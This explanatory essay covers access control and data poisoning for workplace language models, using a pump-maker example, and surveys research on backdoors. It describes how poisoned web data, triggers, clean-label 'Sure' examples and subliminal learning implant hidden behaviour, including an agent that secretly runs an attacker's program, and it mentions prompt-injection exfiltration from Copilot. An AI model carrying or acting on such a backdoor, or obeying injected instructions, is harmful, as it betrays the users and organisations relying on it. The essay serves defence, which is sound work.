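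A model trained on the personnel files still holds them after it is trained to refuse questions about them. Anyone who copies its weights can tell the copy that they are the head of personnel. Refusals can also disclose a secret if the model answers "there is no such letter" for most employees and "access denied" for one. The company should therefore train the model to refuse every such question from an engineer, whether or not a letter exists.

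Sun and colleagues say their method offers no formal guarantee, and recommend using it alongside existing access controls. This seems the right use for all the role-trained models. They could stop an honest manager's assistant from putting a colleague's medical details into a routine summary, where a rare failure would be embarrassing but tolerable. But it would be reckless to let one of them decide whether engineers can read the disciplinary files.

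### Retrieval with permission checks

Retrieval lets ordinary software make the decision. A typical system works as follows.

1. When the company adds a document, the system splits it into passages and stores each one with the document's label and its list of permitted readers.
2. When an employee asks a question, the system identifies the employee and looks up the groups he belongs to.
3. The search program considers only passages that he may read, and places the best matches in the model's input.
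4. The system gives the answer the most restrictive label among those passages.

Labels accumulate much more slowly here, because each new question can start with an empty input. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations loses this advantage unless it also stores the labels of what it remembers.

If a system searches everything first and deletes the forbidden passages afterwards, the number of results can reveal that restricted documents exist. If the engineer asks about a colleague's warning letter and gets two results instead of the usual ten, he can guess that eight restricted documents matched. Filtering before the search avoids this. The system must also keep its stored list of readers up to date. If it copies permissions from the file server at midnight each night, an employee who loses access in the morning can keep asking about the file until then.

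Workplace assistants have not always applied sensitivity labels correctly. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a user's own emails and files, reportedly summarised emails that their labels should have excluded. If the users could already open those emails, nobody gained access to a forbidden message, but the software would still have broken a handling rule, since a label can forbid automated processing as well as restrict who may read. The labels were in place and the software failed to act on them, so this is an implementation fault that a software correction can fix. Customers would have had little reason to suspect it until someone noticed a summary that should not exist.

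Christodorescu and colleagues describe a different problem with Copilot in their list of 11 attacks on AI agents. The attack took data out of the system. They judge that it violated three security principles, because the assistant had more access than it needed, the system did not check every access, and nothing stopped protected information from flowing to the wrong place.

Correct software would prevent only some of these failures. An assistant normally has the same reading rights as its user, so a permission check will correctly let it read both a confidential file and a message from a stranger. If the model follows instructions in the message, the assistant may send the file's contents to someone who should not have them. To prevent this leak, the company must also check labels whenever the assistant sends something, which again raises the problem of deciding which inputs influenced what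 it sends.

Retrieval also exposes old mistakes in permissions. Someone may have saved a salary table years ago in a folder that the whole company can open. The mistake did little harm while nobody knew the table was there, but an assistant will find it as soon as an employee asks what colleagues earn. Even a perfect permission check would approve the request. The pump maker should search for such files and correct their permissions before turning on an assistant.

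### Changes after training

The methods differ most when permissions change. The table compares two common cases: an employee leaves a project, and the company restricts a file after the model has been trained on it.

| System | The employee leaves the project | The company restricts the file |
|---|---|---|
| One model fine-tuned on every file | The company must bar the employee from the whole model | It must retrain the model or bar everyone who may not read the file |
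| Model taught to answer by role | The system sends the employee's new role with the next question | It must teach the model the new rule, and the text stays in the weights |
| Separate expert for each project | The system switches off that project's expert for the employee | It must retrain that expert without the file |
| Retrieval | The new permissions apply at the next question, once the system has updated them | The new label applies in the same way |

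A model trained on roles works well when people change jobs, since the system only has to send a different role, but it works poorly when the company creates a role or changes what an existing role may see. Almheiri and colleagues did not test such changes. Klisura and colleagues also used fixed roles, although their prompt-based versions read the policy each time and so would at least receive the new rules. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, the labels on retrieved documents come with the documents and can change at any time, but the permissions required for the model's own learned knowledge are stored in its weights. If the company reclassifies that knowledge, the weights still contain the old rule.

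Retraining on the remaining files is the cleanest way to remove a restricted file from a model, but it is slow and expensive. If the pump maker retrains every 30 days, a file restricted on a random day stays in the working model for an average of 15 days, plus training time. The Pentagon would face the same problem with a model trained on classified reports each time it tightened access to one of them.

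Dividing the model into modules reduces the amount of retraining. Suppose the company splits its files at random into s equal groups and trains a separate module on each. Restricting one file affects only one module, or 1/s of the work. If k files change at once, the expected number of affected modules is

s · (1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵏ)

In a system with 20 modules, changing one file means retraining one module, or 5% of the system, but changing 20 files means retraining about 13 modules, or 64%. Grouping files that are likely to change together, such as those of a single project, would reduce the number of modules to retrain. Deleting a module takes effect immediately but also removes everything else the module learned. The anchor method changes no weights, so it needs only a few sample questions to add a permission class, but it also removes no knowledge.

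### Machine unlearning

Approximate unlearning tries to remove a file's influence without retraining. Ideally, nobody could distinguish the resulting model from one that had never seen the file. If A is the training procedure, D the training data, d the restricted file and U the unlearning procedure, then for every set S of possible weights,

Pr[U(A(D), d) ∈ S] ≈ Pr[A(D without d) ∈ S]

In one simple method, the developers adjust the weights to increase the model's error on the warning letter, the reverse of normal training, and then train it briefly on other files to repair the damage. The model soon stops reciting the letter. But it may lose only that wording and retain the meaning, so it might still answer a direct question about the warning or continue a paraphrase from somebody's email.

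If the removal goes too far and the model becomes unusually bad at predicting that one letter, the error is itself evidence that the company trained on the letter and later tried to remove it. An attacker who kept the old weights can compare the two models and look for the texts on which they differ most.

NIST's catalogue includes attacks that recovered supposedly unlearned data, which is discouraging for a company that wants to rely on unlearning. To check that a letter is gone, the company would need to test whether further fine-tuning brings it back, and compare the model with one trained without it. Training that comparison model costs as much as the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid.

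Differential privacy reduces the need to remove the letter's influence from the model. If the company trained the model at a low ε, that influence is small, and the company could reasonably leave it in place until the next scheduled retraining, unless the same secret appears in many files.

For an ordinary fine-tuned model, the pump maker should treat approximate unlearning as a temporary measure. Unlearning could make a restricted letter harder to extract while the company retrains the model, but the model's label should stay the same until the new version is ready. The company must then delete or lock away the old weights, including backups and copies on employees' machines, because they still contain what the new version leaves out.

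## Whether integrity ratings and provenance checks stop poisoning

The pump maker rated its manuals high for integrity because a wrong pressure limit could kill someone. That rating measures how much harm a corrupted manual would do. An integrity level instead measures how much the company trusts the manual's source. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe the level as "quality rather than importance".

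The two measures often conflict, and poisoning is most dangerous where they do. The web text used to train the company's base model influences every answer the assistant gives, so corrupting it could do great harm, yet anyone could have written it.

| Data | Integrity rating | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| Product manuals | High | High, because two engineers approve every change |
| Project files | Moderate | Medium, because many employees may edit them |
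| Personnel files | Moderate | Medium, because only personnel officers write them but nobody checks the entries |
| Web text behind the base model | High | Low, because the authors are unknown |

A high integrity rating means the company should protect the data well. It is not a reason to reject a page from a doubtful source, so a company that wants to keep such pages out also needs integrity levels.

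### Biba's rules and the low-water mark

The strict version of Kenneth Biba's rules, from the 1970s, bars a user or program from reading anything below its own integrity level ("no reading down") or writing to anything above it ("no writing up"). If the pump maker runs its training program at the high level, the program may read the manuals but not the project files. An employee who writes a false limit into a project file then cannot corrupt the assistant, but the assistant also learns nothing about the projects.

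Biba also described a more permissive rule, the low-water mark. A program may read anything, but its level then falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read. If i(d) is the integrity level of document d, a model trained on n documents gets the level

i(model) = min(i(d₁), …, i(dₙ))

The high-water mark gives a model the highest secrecy label in its training data, while the low-water mark gives it the lowest trust level. A single web page among a billion trusted documents therefore gives a model the lowest trust level. The pump maker's assistant has that level however carefully the company checks its own files, because the base model was trained on web pages.

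This result usefully bars the assistant from editing the manuals or setting the pressure on a test rig until a trusted person has checked what it proposes, because a low-level program may not write to anything above its level. But the rule also lowers the level of anyone who reads the assistant's answers. An engineer who had asked it one question could no longer edit a manual, and no company would enforce that. Nearly every current language model started from web text, so the rule also gives almost all of them the same level, which does not help a buyer identify careful developers.

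A third Biba policy, the ring policy, lets programs read anything and keep their integrity level, on the assumption that they process their inputs correctly. Companies in effect follow this policy when they train on mixed data. The assumption is reasonable for a backup program, which can copy a false page without being changed by it, but not for a training program, which is meant to change the model according to what it reads.

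Secrecy and integrity also need separate labels. Ray (2018), in lecture notes at Colorado State University, points out that using one label for both imposes conflicting rules that stop all information from moving between classes. Public web text, for example, is the least safe training data for integrity even though it poses the least risk to secrecy. Retrieval with a public base model kept the personnel files out of the weights, but it does not remove any poison already in the base model.

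### Getting poison into web data

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could change the data in practice.

Their first attack exploits the fact that many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired, and an attacker can buy one and serve different pictures from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. They bought some of the domains, served no pictures, and over six months recorded more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. In a private simulation, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025%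 of a dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The second attack targets Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of its articles for others to use. Moderators usually reverse vandalism quickly, but an attacker who knows when Wikipedia will copy an article can edit it just beforehand, so that the copy keeps the false text after moderators correct the live page. Carlini and his co-authors could usually predict the copying time to within about half an hour. Without making any edits, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably reduce the figure. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the domain attack and found none.

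Wikipedia makes up only a tiny part of a modern training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route into the rest of the web, the comment sections under articles. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, and simulated the attack on saved copies instead of posting anything. The chance that a poisoned comment reaches the training data is the product of three probabilities:

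P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The estimates were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try nearly 190,000 pages, of which about 6,300 would have comments. The attacker can do this with automated posting, although some sites require an account and others would delete the comments before the archive copied them.

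### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to state the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed share, larger models are safer, because they train on more text and the attacker has to supply more poisoned text. A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that at least one kind of backdoor does not need a fixed share.

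*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for efficient training, and the largest of these trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that ratio. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

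The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

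The 250 poisoned documents held about 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its training data. For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%. If poisoning required 0.1% of the training data, as traditionally assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison the largest model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

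The figure of 250 does not hold in every case, however. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-weight model, testing a backdoor that made an AI agent secretly use a software tool. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the run's random starting point, and the training error did not indicate whether the attack would succeed.

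In their May 2025 guidance, NSA and its partners suggest adding more clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Both studies cast doubt on this advice. It may work against a plain false claim, since true documents about the same valve contradict the claim directly. It is unlikely to work against a backdoor, because clean documents never contain the trigger, so the model can't learn from them how to respond to it. In the *SilentCall* experiments, clean data helped the attacker by confining the misbehaviour to the trigger, which made it harder to notice.

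Training on clean data after the poison is more promising than training on the two together. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models go through.

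### Backdoors that survive later training

A company that buys a finished model wants to know how much of the poisoning survives the developer's later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned to make the models download and run a program from the attacker's website. They then used three stages of clean training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

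The two triggers compared were an odd string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, and any file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Ordinary file location | Odd string |
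|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability. The pump maker could run all its acceptance tests on such a model and notice nothing wrong.

The experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the gibberish study. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, the odd string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. They did not test the more effective trigger with so few documents. These results therefore do not show that 250 web pages can take control of any commercial agent. A persistent backdoor with a damaging action seems to need at least thousands of documents, which somebody with automated posting tools could still produce.

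Larger models were more vulnerable in this study, but Graf and colleagues found the reverse. They planted text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing or Airbus, and checked which one the model preferred. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The results may differ because the attackers planted different things. Ordinary conversations can change a model's general preferences, but they never include a hidden trigger. No experiment has compared the two kinds of poisoning directly, and current commercial models are far larger than any in these studies.

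### Poison that looks harmless

An engineer who reviews a project file can catch a false pressure limit by comparing it with the manual, but some poisoned data contains nothing false to find.

Researchers demonstrated this with pictures before text. In 2018 Ali Shafahi and colleagues made faint changes to a picture of a dog so that an image classifier represented it internally much like a particular picture of a fish. They added the altered picture to the training data with the correct answer, "dog". After training, the classifier classified the fish as a dog. One altered picture was enough when the developers retrained only the last layer of an existing model. A person checking the dataset would see a dog marked as a dog and approve it. Specialists call this a clean-label attack; in machine learning, a "label" is the right answer to an example.

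*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a similar attack on language models. The poisoned examples pair a trigger with the single word "Sure" and contain no harmful answer, so a filter that searches for dangerous text would find none. After fine-tuning, the model completes harmful requests when the trigger is present.

Hu and colleagues also tested two kinds of poison and found that the less conspicuous kind worked better. The more conspicuous kind imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger. The other stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note about a routine software repair. With the file-location trigger and the largest model, the prose succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the imitation conversations on 3.2%. The researchers suggest that the model learned a supposed fact from the prose and that later training did not correct it.

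A surprising case is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in July 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. In another test, the teacher tended to give harmful answers, and the student picked up some of that tendency from the teacher's numbers, even after the researchers had removed ones with sinister associations, such as 666.

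The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers attribute the effect to shared starting weights. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate the teacher, each adjustment also makes it slightly more like the teacher in other respects. The numbers have no hidden meaning that a person or an unrelated model could read.

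This matters to the pump maker if it fine-tunes on practice questions written by another copy of its base model, as many companies do to save money. Inspecting the questions would not reveal an unwanted trait, but a record of which model wrote them would at least show the company that one was possible. However, the researchers controlled the whole training set, whereas an outside attacker would have to guess the base model and supply most of the examples.

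### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The owner computes and stores the hash of an approved file. Before training, the program computes the hash of the file it received and rejects the file if the two hashes differ. This stops the attack through expired domains if the publisher computed the hashes before the attacker bought the domain. Publishers of six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem.

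The protection also discards a lot of good data. One of the datasets had 3.3 million images in 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites routinely resize and recompress pictures. A less strict hash would still match after such changes, but an attacker could design a poisoned image that matches too. The pump maker would lose much less, since it stores its own files and nobody else resizes them.

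A digital signature also identifies the person who approved the file. NSA and its partners advise having the original data signed and every later revision signed by whoever made it. If an employee enters a false pressure limit and signs the page, the signature will still be valid, because it shows that the page has not changed since that employee signed it, not that the limit is correct. Web pages often have no trusted original either, so if a page was already poisoned when the crawler visited and hashed it, the poisoned copy will pass later hash checks.

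Delaying the use of new data can catch some of what hashes miss. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes before finalising a copy of Wikipedia would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators reverse from 50% to 90%. The pump maker could hold new project pages back from training for a month to give colleagues who use them time to notice mistakes, though this works only for pages that somebody reads.

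### Provenance and filtering

NSA and its partners recommend keeping provenance records in a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them. If an engineer discovers a false limit, the company can look up who wrote it, find that person's other pages, and identify every version of the assistant that trained on them. The company still has to retrain those versions, but it knows which ones and on what data.

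Developers can filter data to remove poison before training, but the joint guidance concedes that at web scale this is "a best-effort endeavor". In Graf and colleagues' simulation, standard quality filters let through 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments and 7.2% of pages with ordinary ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Those filters screen for poor writing rather than malicious intent. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. This removed most unnatural poison, such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

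Poisoned documents can be so rare that most of what a filter flags is harmless. If the 13-billion-weight model's 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand would flag about 260,000 of them, along with at most 250 poisoned ones. Nobody would check them all by hand, so the developer would have to delete all the flagged documents or loosen the filter.

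Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly every poisoned document, because so few are enough for an attack. This is true when the documents have no traceable connection, but provenance makes the task much easier when they share an author. A filter that detects only 1% of poisoned documents has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250, and the company can then remove everything else by the same author. This assumes that the detections are independent and that someone recognises the flagged page as an attack rather than an honest mistake. An attacker on the open web would also use many accounts, but employees inside a company sign in under their own names, so a weak filter combined with a good record of authorship could be quite strong there.

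### Cryptographically authenticated sources

Training data sometimes comes from outsiders who might invent it. Juels and Koushanfar (2024), in *Props for Machine-Learning Security*, give the example of a patient who offers her medical record to a company training a diagnostic model. If she sends a file, the company cannot tell whether she has altered it. An ordinary secure web connection proves to her that the record came from the hospital, but she cannot use it to prove this to anyone else.

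Under Juels and Koushanfar's proposal, a patient logs in to the hospital's website through a special app. The app produces a proof that her record came from that site, using either a protected area of a computer chip or cryptography alone. She can delete her name first, and the proof then shows that the deletion was the only change. The hospital does not need to alter its website. Juels and Koushanfar say existing tools can do this, but acknowledge that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in the protected chips.

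The pump maker could use the method to collect pressure readings from its customers' monitoring systems, which would prevent a competitor from submitting invented failures. The readings could still be wrong if a sensor was faulty or a customer's technician entered a false value. In Biba's terms, authentication proves that data came from a particular source, so the company can apply the right integrity level to it, but somebody still has to decide how far to trust the hospital or the customer.

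### Partitioned training with voting

The safeguards so far depend on knowing something about the data or its author, but another approach limits how much any single record can affect the model, whoever wrote it. *Development-time threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends training several models in separately protected environments and ignoring any model whose answer differs from the others'. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed a version of this approach with a mathematical guarantee.

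1. A fixed rule, such as a hash of its contents, assigns each record to exactly one of 50 groups.
2. The developers train a separate model on each group.
3. All 50 models answer each question, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Suppose an engineer asks whether a valve's limit is 10 bar (answer A) or 16 bar (answer B), and 31 models vote for A and 19 for B. Adding one poisoned record affects only one group, so at worst it moves one vote from A to B and narrows the lead by two. With five poisoned records, A still wins by 26 to 24. With six, the vote could be tied at 25 each. In general, if A has n_A votes and B has n_B, then r added records cannot change the result as long as

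r < (n_A − n_B) / 2

The guarantee does not depend on what the records contain, so it holds against clean-label poison and against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The guarantee covers only five records, far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues used, because it assumes the worst case, in which a single record can corrupt a model. If corrupting each of the 50 models took about 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would need to corrupt seven models to win this vote, using 1,750 documents sent to the right groups. If the assignment rule were secret, the attacker could not choose the groups and might need around 12,500. No experiment has tested that estimate, so a cautious company should rely only on the five-record guarantee.

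Provenance can make the guarantee more useful. If the pump maker puts all of one author's pages in the same group, the limit of five applies to dishonest employees instead of pages, and an employee who writes a hundred false pages still controls only one vote. Separate experts for each project don't provide this protection, because a gate may give most of the weight to the one poisoned expert.

Each of the 50 models learns from a fiftieth of the data and is less accurate, and the company has to run all 50 for each question. Voting also works best for questions with a few fixed answers. Two models rarely write the same paragraph, so a chatbot's models would have to vote on each word. A more basic problem for the pump maker is that if all 50 models start from the same public base model, they share any backdoor in it and could vote unanimously for the wrong answer. To avoid this, someone would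 have to train 50 base models on separate parts of the web, which would be far too expensive for a company of this kind.

### Write controls on curated data

Defenders of classification can fairly object that most of these experiments concern the open web, where no company controls who writes what. The pump maker, by contrast, chose every file in its fine-tuning data, knows every author, and can decide who may change the files. A trusted-source rule could admit pressure limits to the training set only from approved manuals, which would keep out the false project page even if nobody recognised it as false.

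Ordinary security controls cover much of the remaining risk. OWASP recommends keeping training data in a separate area, limiting access to people who need it, and watching for suspicious changes, such as edits outside office hours. NSA and its partners advise protecting data from insiders as soon as the organisation receives it, and stopping a training run if the database fails its integrity check. An employee who needed 750 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor would have trouble adding them unnoticed with these controls in place.

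This reply is largely convincing for curated data, because an organisation can use its existing permissions and approval procedures against poisoning if it adds integrity levels to its ratings. But the thresholds from the experiments are not entirely reassuring, because they apply to backdoors. Planting a plain false limit for an obscure valve that no other document mentions might take far fewer pages. With retrieval, one page is enough, because the assistant reads it directly when someone asks. OWASP therefore recommends protecting a retrieval collection like training data. An engineer with authority to approve changes to the manuals could also abuse it.

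None of these controls covers the base model. Under the joint guidance, buyers should ask the model's developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. A developer could give that assurance honestly and still be wrong, because a good backdoor goes undetected.

Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do than to guarantee clean data. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it few permissions, and require a person's approval for risky commands. These measures apply the part of Biba's rule that forbids a program to write to anything more trusted than itself. The pump maker's assistant gives advice and runs no commands, so the equivalent check is an ordinary program that compares every pressure limit in an answer with the approved manual before the engineer sees it.
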